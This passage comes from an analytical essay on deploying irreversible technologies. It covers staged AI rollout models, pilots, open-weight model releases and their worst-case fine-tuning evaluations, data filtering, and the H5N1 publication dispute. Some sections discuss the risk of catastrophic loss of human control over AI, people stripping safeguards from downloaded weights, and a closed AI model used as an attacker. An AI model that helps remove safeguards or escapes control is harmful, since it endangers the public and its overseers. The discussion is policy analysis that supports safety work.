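x = 1/2 + (b − pd) / (2δp(d − b))

The developer should start at full scale only if the probability of harm is at most 1 in 7, the same probability at which waiting for certain knowledge became worthwhile. The two thresholds match because use near full scale is almost sure to reveal whether the system is harmful, so holding back the last few users is much like waiting for a perfect test.

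Learning by deploying can also justify a deployment that would otherwise look bad. If the probability of harm is 27%, deploying permanently at full scale loses 1.6 on average, so a developer who could not learn from deployment should not deploy. Starting at 45% of full scale is worth about 0.8, because good news in the first period would justify expanding. If the probability of harm is above roughly 29%, the developer should not deploy at all. The best starting scale jumps from about 41% to zero at that threshold, because a very small start would reveal too little to change the developer's decision.

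If the developer can withdraw the system after the first period, it should deploy either fully or not at all. Full deployment is worthwhile as long as

p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

which is 40% in the example, compared with 25% if it could learn nothing. These thresholds come from solving the payoff equations in the manuscript that Gans circulated in January 2024. The formulas printed there contain algebra slips, and would put the reversible cut-off at 67%, the best irreversible start at five sixths and the point for staying out at 33%.

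The table shows how the prospect of learning should change first-period deployment, compared with a developer who cannot learn.

| Source of knowledge | Reversible deployment | Irreversible deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Deploy more | Deploy less if it already looked worthwhile; perhaps more if it did not |
| Research | No change | Deploy less if it already looked worthwhile; otherwise no change |

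The 40% cut-off should make a developer uneasy. "Reversible" here means only that someone can withdraw the cause. At 40%, the developer accepts an expected loss of 6 in the first period to find out whether the second will be better, and the people who suffer the damage may never share in that later gain. The formula offsets the loss against the gain because it measures both in the same units, and using the same units needs a separate defence if the damage is a death.

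### When tests and use both teach

Developers can usually learn from both testing and deployment. As the previous section showed, waiting is worth 2 + 6q if tests catch a real harm with probability q and raise no false alarms. This beats starting at two thirds of full scale once q exceeds about 44%. But the developer can also run the tests while deploying on a smaller scale. If testing and deployment reveal harms independently, tests that catch half of all real harms reduce the best irreversible start from two thirds of full scale to one third, which is worth 5.33. Once tests catch two thirds of real harms, the best start is zero.

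So a developer needs a rough idea of what share of harms its tests catch. It could look at past systems and count how many of the harms that emerged after launch had already shown up in testing.

What we learn by waiting and what we learn by deploying often depend on each other. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for a long time, in which case neither a brief large release nor a long small one would reveal it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides each period how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back. The firm learns as the scale grows and as time passes, and the two can interact. In the model, the firm gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is harmful. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

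They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then makes that path a cap. The firm may go slower but not faster, and the cap changes as the regulator learns. In the running example, where tests catch half of real harms, the cap would be one third of full scale in the first period. It would then rise to full scale if no harm emerged, and otherwise stay at one third.

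Of the policies Koh and Sanguanmoo consider, including taxes, the cap gives the best guarantee when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn. If the firm learns nothing extra, no policy can do better than the regulator's own best path, so the value of that path is the most any policy can guarantee. A firm that stays below the cap has seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society has at least as much reason to want it to hold back. Society therefore does at least as well under the cap as it would under the regulator's own path. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep once the firm had started scaling up.

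The guarantee takes the regulator's own beliefs as given, so a regulator who badly misjudges the danger will set a bad limit. Somebody must also measure the scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide. They say the 2023 public call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this before the break-in at Hugging Face, and even without that incident, the absence of harm so far would be weak evidence about some dangers.

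### When waiting is for making the system safer

So far, the developer has used the time to find out whether a system is harmful. Researchers can also use it to make the system less harmful, in which case the value of waiting depends on how productive their safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this productivity as the central unknown. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable models and safety research. A regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The regulator also wants to promise a deadline, so that no stage of development arrives more than a set number of months late.

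The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A regime of outside assessors and risk caps would cut that chance to about 40%. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows 12 months of delay. To turn the 40% figure into a rate of progress, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start. Under that assumption, a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later risk.

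Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

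One workable plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the full-speed development path a year late. Since computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, the laboratory can then develop at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, another version of the plan would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

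These results are fragile because the plan relies on what researchers learn from early models continuing to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Working on stronger models may also teach researchers more. If safety research became three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the earlier knowledge became useless, the best time to begin a one-year pause would move from the start to about month nine. At the scenario's own ceiling, though, no start date would work for such a pause. Even if it began at once, the laboratory would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the later models under the ceiling, and the deadline allows only 12.

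If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. A rule limiting capabilities research to a small fixed share of computing power would then raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model.

Many people will reject the 75% figure. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Using these lower figures leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. The safety gain would be much smaller in absolute terms, and someone who starts from 5% may well think that 13% of five years' services is too much to give up.

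### Pilots

A pilot lets a few people use a system for a limited time before anyone commits to a full launch. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, compares pilots with deploying and waiting from the point of view of a single company. Both waiting and running a pilot let the company see how far AI improves before it commits money, but with a pilot it also learns to prepare its data, train its staff and check the system's output.

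The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of these skills exceeds the pilot's cost. Suppose the skills would add 3 to the profit from a later launch, and the company has a 60% chance of launching later even without them. Their expected value is then at least 1.8, so the pilot is worth running at any cost below that. It may be worth running at a somewhat higher cost too, because the skills could make an otherwise unprofitable launch profitable.

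Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to postpone full deployment, because the system may become obsolete rather than because it may do damage. A company that installs a system today may get only part of later improvements unless it pays to rebuild the system. If running the system teaches the company nothing extra, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance of a later launch exceeds the share of improvements that today's system would gain without a rebuild.

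The skills in this model are for using AI profitably. A pilot can build them without revealing anything about harm to outsiders, so a successful business pilot is poor evidence that a system is safe. A pilot is evidence of safety only if it tests for a particular harm and is likely to detect that harm if it exists.

In the running example, the value of a pilot depends heavily on how many of the real harms it would reveal. Suppose the full launch is irreversible, but the developer can end a pilot at one tenth of full scale. If the pilot would reveal 90% of real harms, it is worth 7.6, close to the 8 from waiting for a perfect test. If it would reveal only 10%, in proportion to its size as in Gans's model, it is worth 2.8, less than the 4 from launching at once. The pilot and the immediate launch are worth the same if the pilot would reveal 30%. A pilot is most useful when the full launch cannot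 be undone. If the developer could withdraw a full launch as easily as a pilot, launching in full would be worth 10.

### What limited use can reveal

Limited use reveals harms that are frequent, quick and easy to trace to the system. Wrong advice about doses, unfair rejections of loan applicants and software crashes should appear among a few thousand users, if somebody checks the outcomes. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a pilot with 3,000 users has about a 95% chance of revealing it. For a fault that affects one user in a million, the same chance requires three million users, which is too many to count as limited use.

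Slow harms are harder to catch. The trial that ended sales of Vioxx found the added risk in patients who had taken it for more than eighteen months, so a six-month pilot could easily have missed it. Adding more users would not have helped much, because the pilot would still have been too short. If even full use in the running example revealed only half of real harms by the end of the first period, the best irreversible start would rise to five sixths of full scale, but it would be worth only 4.08, hardly more than launching fully. Holding users back achieves little if the harm is discovered too late to protect them. Waiting would then be better if laboratory tests caught more than about 35% of real harms.

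Some harms arise only when many people use a system at once. Gans points out that laboratory research can find a system's direct effects but not what happens once people adjust to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and still change behaviour widely after its release. AI that writes essays could discourage students because it makes assessment harder, but in the long run it could give them new ways to learn. A pilot that gives the system to one pupil in twenty will miss many of these effects, because teachers will go on setting the same essays. A trial in whole schools would reveal more, though it still could not show what happens when universities and employers respond.

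Pilots also tend to miss deliberate misuse. The developer usually chooses the participants and knows who they are, so they are unlikely to include criminals. The developer can pay experts to attack the system, but this is a form of testing, and what it learns depends on how well the experts imitate people with other motives and more time.

Rare disasters are the hardest harms to learn about. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives the examples of a pandemic caused by biotechnology and a market crash caused by new financial instruments. Until a disaster happens, people see only quiet years and grow more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose a dangerous system in full use would cause a disaster in one year out of twenty. After five quiet years, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the system was dangerous should still put the chance at 16%. People would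 eventually learn that such a system is dangerous by using it, but only once it had caused a disaster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this slow growth of confidence is the worst case for a regulator who relies on a simple tax. At each step, the firm becomes just optimistic enough to continue, while a regulator with the same belief would stop, and the losses to society have no upper limit. Their remedy resembles a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out new products under relaxed rules. The firm pays a fixed fee and may then develop the technology freely up to a hard quota. The regulator raises the quota only when it comes to believe the technology is less dangerous, however confident the firm is. For rare disasters, that change in belief will have to come mostly from research and near misses, since a few more years without a disaster should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

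## Judging released model weights

Taxes, quotas and pilots work only while somebody can still restrict access to a system. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up that control, but the resulting harm varies. A release that gives the public a dangerous ability years early might do more harm than one that adds a model much like those people already have.

### What the developer gives up

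An open-weight release fails the first of the three tests, because nobody can withdraw the cause. Websites that host the files can take them down, but one saved copy is enough to make more. The files are also small enough to keep at home. OpenAI published an open model in two sizes in August 2025, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, as many laptops have, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that current AI rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. The release is irreversible in practice because a developer can't count on everyone deleting their copies, though in principle they could.

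Releasing a model's weights also ends the developer's ability to see misuse, cut off users and correct the model. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can shut down accounts. Downloaded models have no such filter, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). People who hold a model's weights can also remove the safeguards trained into it.

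A developer that cannot see how people use its model also learns less from deploying it. If it never sees the misuse, it will not know what to correct in its next model. Outside researchers can partly make up for this, since they can examine published weights directly and may find faults that the developer missed.

The second test is whether anyone can repair the damage, which depends on what people do with the model. Even repairable harm, such as fraud, is harder to repair once the weights are released, because the developer has no record of who targeted whom.

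A release partly passes the third test. The developer can keep its next model closed, and a government can regulate later models, but neither can take back this one. Whatever they decide later, anybody with the right hardware can still do at least what this model makes possible.

### The LLaMA leak

A single leak can defeat a policy of giving model weights only to trusted people, as Meta learned in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists had a version running on laptops.

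No known disaster followed, partly because LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards. Meta could not withdraw it, but there was little damage to repair, and the company could still choose differently for its next model. In July 2023 it went further and published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### OpenAI's open model of 2025

OpenAI had planned to publish its open model in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo reported. His colleague Aidan Clark said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it retires its hosted models. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted both men. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about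 three weeks late.

Before the release, a team at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if other people modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe altering the larger version to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They simulated an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

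The altered model stayed below the "High" threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below the threshold. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two did about equally well overall. In cybersecurity, every version scored below o3, and no model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network unaided.

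OpenAI also asked whether the release would give the public more biological capability than open models already did. It concluded that any increase would be small, because on most of the tests at least one open model already performed nearly as well. Two of those models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and adding them to the comparison made OpenAI's own model look like a smaller advance.

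SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. This was serious scrutiny for a voluntary exercise, although OpenAI itself decided which advice to follow and whether to publish.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their results. They did not alter the rival models as they had altered OpenAI's, so they probably underestimated the rivals, which would make OpenAI's release look riskier than it was. They also had little specialised data, used fairly simple tools and relied mostly on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, which may have made the release look safer than it was.

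The greater difficulty is that they measured what an attacker could do in August 2025. Someone who kept the weights can combine them with better tools in 2028. A company that hosts its model can test it again and respond, but a test of published weights has to remain valid for as long as anyone finds them useful. A developer should therefore want a margin below the danger threshold to allow for improvements other people will make.

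The delay itself was a small loss compared with the permanence of the release. In the worked example, the benefits were 10 and the possible damage was 40. If people will use the model for three years, and one month of testing would settle whether it is harmful, the developer should test first whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 109. If the tests would catch only half of real harms and never raise a false alarm, the threshold is still only about 1 in 57.

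### Theft is a release that nobody chose

A company can lose control of its weights without publishing them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter from Microsoft and many co-signatories defending open models, notes that closed models "can be breached". The developer can't monitor, revoke or patch a stolen copy, and may not even know it exists. The public gets none of the benefits of openness unless the thief publishes the files, and nobody has tested the model on the assumption that an attacker would hold the weights.

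So a hosted deployment is only as reversible as the developer's security allows. In the running example, reversible deployment is worth 10. Suppose a thief with a stolen copy would still do the second period's damage of 40 after the developer stopped a harmful system. Each 10 percentage points of theft risk then lowers the deployment's value by 0.8. A single thief would usually do less damage than general use, but a hostile government with a large computing centre might do more.

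The company can remove this risk by improving its security or by not training the model. Postponing the launch does not remove it if the company has already trained the model and stored its weights.

### Counting months of earlier access

People who favour a release often argue that similar weights will soon be available anyway. If a comparable open model would otherwise appear in four months, they argue, the release brings public access forward by four months, and the developer is responsible only for the harm done in that time. This is an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to those that already exist or are expected soon.

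Recent measurements suggest that open models trail closed ones by only a few months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

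Suppose misuse of a new frontier model would cause $3 million of harm a month. If its developer publishes the weights, and a comparable open model would have appeared four months later, the release adds $12 million of harm. With a seven-month gap, it adds $21 million. If nobody else would have published a comparable model for five years, it adds $180 million.

The developer does not know which of these cases it is in. Let L be the expected gap in months, T the number of months for which the model stays useful, and u the probability that no comparable open model appears in that time. The expected number of months of extra access is then

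(1 − u) × L + u × T

The table gives the result for a useful life of five years.

| Gap if a comparable model appears | Certain to appear | 5% chance that none appears | 20% chance that none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 4 | 6.8 | 15.2 |
| 7 months (the top of AISI's recent range) | 7 | 9.7 | 17.6 |
| 10 months (the top of its range for most of 2025) | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |

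A small chance that nobody else would publish soon matters more than the exact gap. If the gap is four months, that chance accounts for more than half of the extra access once it exceeds about 6%. Anyone relying on the argument should therefore spend more effort on who else would publish, and why, than on whether the gap is four months or seven.

The gap also differs between abilities, so a developer should measure it on the ability that could cause harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, came close to the leading American models overall. But The Decoder reported that it trailed them by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks. Publishing one of those American models could therefore bring dangerous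 cyber capabilities forward by more than the overall gap of four months.

These gaps apply to a model at the closed frontier. If the gap is four months, a developer that publishes a model already three months behind the frontier would bring access forward by only about one month. OpenAI's 2025 model brought access to biology capabilities forward even less, because existing open models had largely caught up with it in biology before its release.

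### Where the argument fails

If comparable weights will be released anyway, most of their benefits will arrive anyway too. Users who would have had a similar model in four months gain only four months of use from the earlier release. If harms and benefits arrive at a steady rate, the shorter period reduces both by the same proportion. A release that does more harm than good over five years therefore also does more harm than good over four months, though the net harm may be small.

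The rate may not be steady, either. The first months can be the worst, because banks, hospitals and software companies have not yet prepared for the new kind of attack. The Decoder noted that open models are much cheaper to run and reported AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time. A month's head start may be worth a lot to the people who have to repair the software.

Every company that releases a model can argue that its own release adds little harm because comparable models are, or soon will be, available. Suppose three companies would publish comparable models now, in four months and in eight months. The first says that its release adds only four months of access, and the other two say that theirs add nothing because the first model is already out. All three are right about their own release, and the harm added by each release, counted separately, totals $12 million.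 Yet if neither they nor anyone else had published such a model, the public would have avoided $180 million of harm over five years.

A similar problem arises when each model is slightly more dangerous than the last. If every new release helps attackers 2% more than the best existing one, no single step looks alarming, but the danger doubles after 35 releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did so in 2025, when it checked its model against a fixed threshold as well as against rival models. If it had used only the comparison with rivals, the existence of Qwen and Kimi would have made the release easier to justify.

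The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability needs stronger evidence to justify the release than those who follow, because it cannot point to an existing open model, only to a forecast that one will appear. If the forecast is wrong, nobody can take the release back. Other developers then use the published model as the baseline for judging their own, and rivals can study it and build on it, which may make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

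### The case for openness

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry letter of 24 July to the surprise at Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American research through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The letter was signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and, by Lawfare's count, more than 230 other companies and organisations, including Google and OpenAI.

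The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that openness lets start-ups, universities and public bodies build on a strong model without paying to train one, lowers prices through competition, and lets customers keep their data on their own machines. A clinic, for example, could run OpenAI's larger open model without sending patients' details to anyone, and OpenAI reported that this model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations.

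A developer that can withdraw a hosted model also has power over the model's users. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. Businesses that relied on either model abruptly lost access, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights from a business that runs them on its own computers.

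Some supporters of openness argue that closed models could also cause irreversible harm. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If a few companies or governments controlled the only capable systems, other people might lose the ability to choose differently. Someone who considers only the permanence of a release would miss this risk.

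The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Their best example is Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that the company's investigators turned to open models after the safeguards of closed models blocked their work, because analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. The attacker was also a closed model, and keeping its weights private had not kept it contained.

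In this case, open weights met a defender's real need that closed models did not. A hosted model with fewer restrictions, offered only to verified security teams, might also have met it. We also cannot infer from one defence how many attackers the same open models have helped. Nobody can count those attackers, because the developers cannot see who uses the models.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In a post of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubts that wide access favours defenders. He fears that in biology it favours attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Software owners, by contrast,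 can sometimes repair a flaw within days.

Amodei supports export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In practice the tests would burden open models more. If a hosted model fails, its developer can add filters, restrict who uses it and try again, but users of an open model can remove most safeguards its developer might add. This difference could soon matter because, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report in September arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks.

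Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell the chips and computing services that open models run on. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. This middle position seems the most defensible.

### What governments can still do after publication

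The order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worked because Anthropic held the weights. A similar order could not have shut down a model whose weights had been published. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed some closed weights under export control but exempted published ones. The next administration soon dropped the rule.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computer chips are the obvious one because, although anyone can copy published weights, it takes a lot of hardware to serve a large model to millions of users, run thousands of copies for an attack, or train a stronger successor. Amodei maintains that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Chip controls could therefore slow the next release and limit how widely people use the last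 one, but they would do little to stop someone from running a small model on a laptop.

Sanctions, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said are "on the table", could deter a laboratory from publishing again or drive away its customers, but they would not remove existing copies. Banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do even less for safety, as Amodei points out, because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate businesses. A ban could also backfire if governments discouraged American open models at the same time. A writer for Just Security expects that shutting down American open-weight development would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

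Another proposal is to act only after something goes wrong. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly to them. The writer expects that criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and that a ban would follow. Even in bioterrorism, the writer expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably give warning of a large one. The strongest counterargument, which the essay also gives, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small one may never come.

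A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but the model behind the attack would remain in circulation, along with every stronger model published before the government acted. This may be tolerable for hacking, because software owners can repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, making the model less dangerous with age. People cannot update their immune systems that way, so waiting for a first disaster is a much better plan for harms against which defences improve quickly.

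### Filtering the training data

A developer can also make a release less dangerous through data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Most safeguards instead teach a model to refuse certain requests. With data filtering, someone who downloads the weights has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than undoing a refusal.

OpenAI used a mild form of this on its 2025 model, filtering out hazardous biosecurity material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology when neither refused to answer. The cut brought no easy gain in safety, though the team suggests that attackers may get no quick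 gain from restoring the data either. Halving the data is a weak test of the idea, since a model may learn most of a subject from half the texts about it.

In *Deep ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The models resisted extensive retraining on such material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion weights compared with 117 billion in OpenAI's larger open model. A bigger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

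This is promising evidence that filtering helps with a narrow set of dangers, those that depend on specific knowledge, such as the details of a pathogen. Using that knowledge also takes practical laboratory skill, which is a further barrier. Filtering makes a release less harmful but not reversible, so the filter has to be right when the weights are published.

Filtering looks much less useful against cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to repair it. When OpenAI's altered model failed at hacking tasks, it was mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon. Developers are working to fix these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at ordinary jobs.

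## Judging the spread of hazardous knowledge

A filter can keep hazardous knowledge out of one model, but it cannot help once the knowledge is public. A journal can retract a paper and a website can delete a page, but readers keep their copies and memories. Knowledge that has spread usually fails the first test of reversibility because nobody can withdraw it. People may still be able to prevent or repair the resulting harm, or control the materials and skills an attacker would need.

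*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, such as a recipe that works, people cannot correct it as they could a false rumour.

*Types of information hazards* summarises Bostrom's sub-types of hazard, which help to show what secrecy can still protect. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public. Announcing that something can be done reveals the idea immediately, but the details may stay secret for years.

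### The dispute over two flu papers

In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

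H5N1 did not spread from person to person in any sustained way, but it seemed very deadly. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites a count from Fouchier's team of 340 deaths among 577 confirmed cases by January 2012. It also reports Peter Palese's objection that the count missed mild and symptomless infections, so the true death rate was lower.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on research that others could misuse, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012) explained that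 the board saw a possible harm of "unusually high magnitude" and judged it greater than the benefits of full publication.

By then the idea was already public. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference and, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, had called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Redaction could keep only the details secret, and perhaps not for long, because both teams had used well-known techniques and other laboratories were likely to consider similar experiments.

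The board soon changed its mind. As *One Study, Two Paths* recounts, a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 led 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries to write a letter calling for full publication. The American government then asked the board to look at revised papers with additional data. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes.

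According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, as the editor of *Science* stressed in a statement quoted in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose vaccines. It worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, and would cooperate less in return.

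The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses were as dangerous as the original strain, and that his paper would therefore directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that health officials would gain much, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The board also had a practical reason to reverse itself. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board had wanted to share the details only with those people, but it had to choose between publishing everything and keeping the details from nearly everyone.

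The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, accepted the new advice in April. The Dutch government was still using export-control law to hold up Fouchier's paper, CIDRAP News reported in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him a licence.

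Both sides feared an irreversible loss. Opponents of publication feared losing control of the details, while supporters feared losing time to prepare, which could not be recovered if a pandemic came first. The damage to international cooperation was probably easier to repair, though it would take time.

Delaying publication by about five months seems to have been worthwhile, because in that time the board learned things that changed most members' view of the danger. If the new data had been alarming, the board could still have advised against publishing. No known attack has used either paper, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because both papers will stay available to anyone who wants to misuse them later.

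The board said that people should deal with such risks early in a research project, well before a manuscript is ready to publish. By December 2011, both teams and their reviewers already knew the details. A funder could have refused or changed the experiments before they began, without having to keep anything secret. Researchers could still choose whether to run later experiments, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily paused similar work for what became a year.

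### Skills that nobody has written down

Knowledge can sometimes disappear without anyone withdrawing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people have not put into words. Younger designers learn it by working with experienced ones. If design stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work rather than copy it all from documents.

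The wartime bomb project gives this view some support. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

A later case shows that skills can decay even in a rich country that still has the weapons. In the 2000s, American engineers refurbishing an old warhead found that they could no longer make Fogbank, one of its materials. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records and that nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The government had the time and money to recover the knowledge, but doing so involved long delays and cost tens of millions of dollars.

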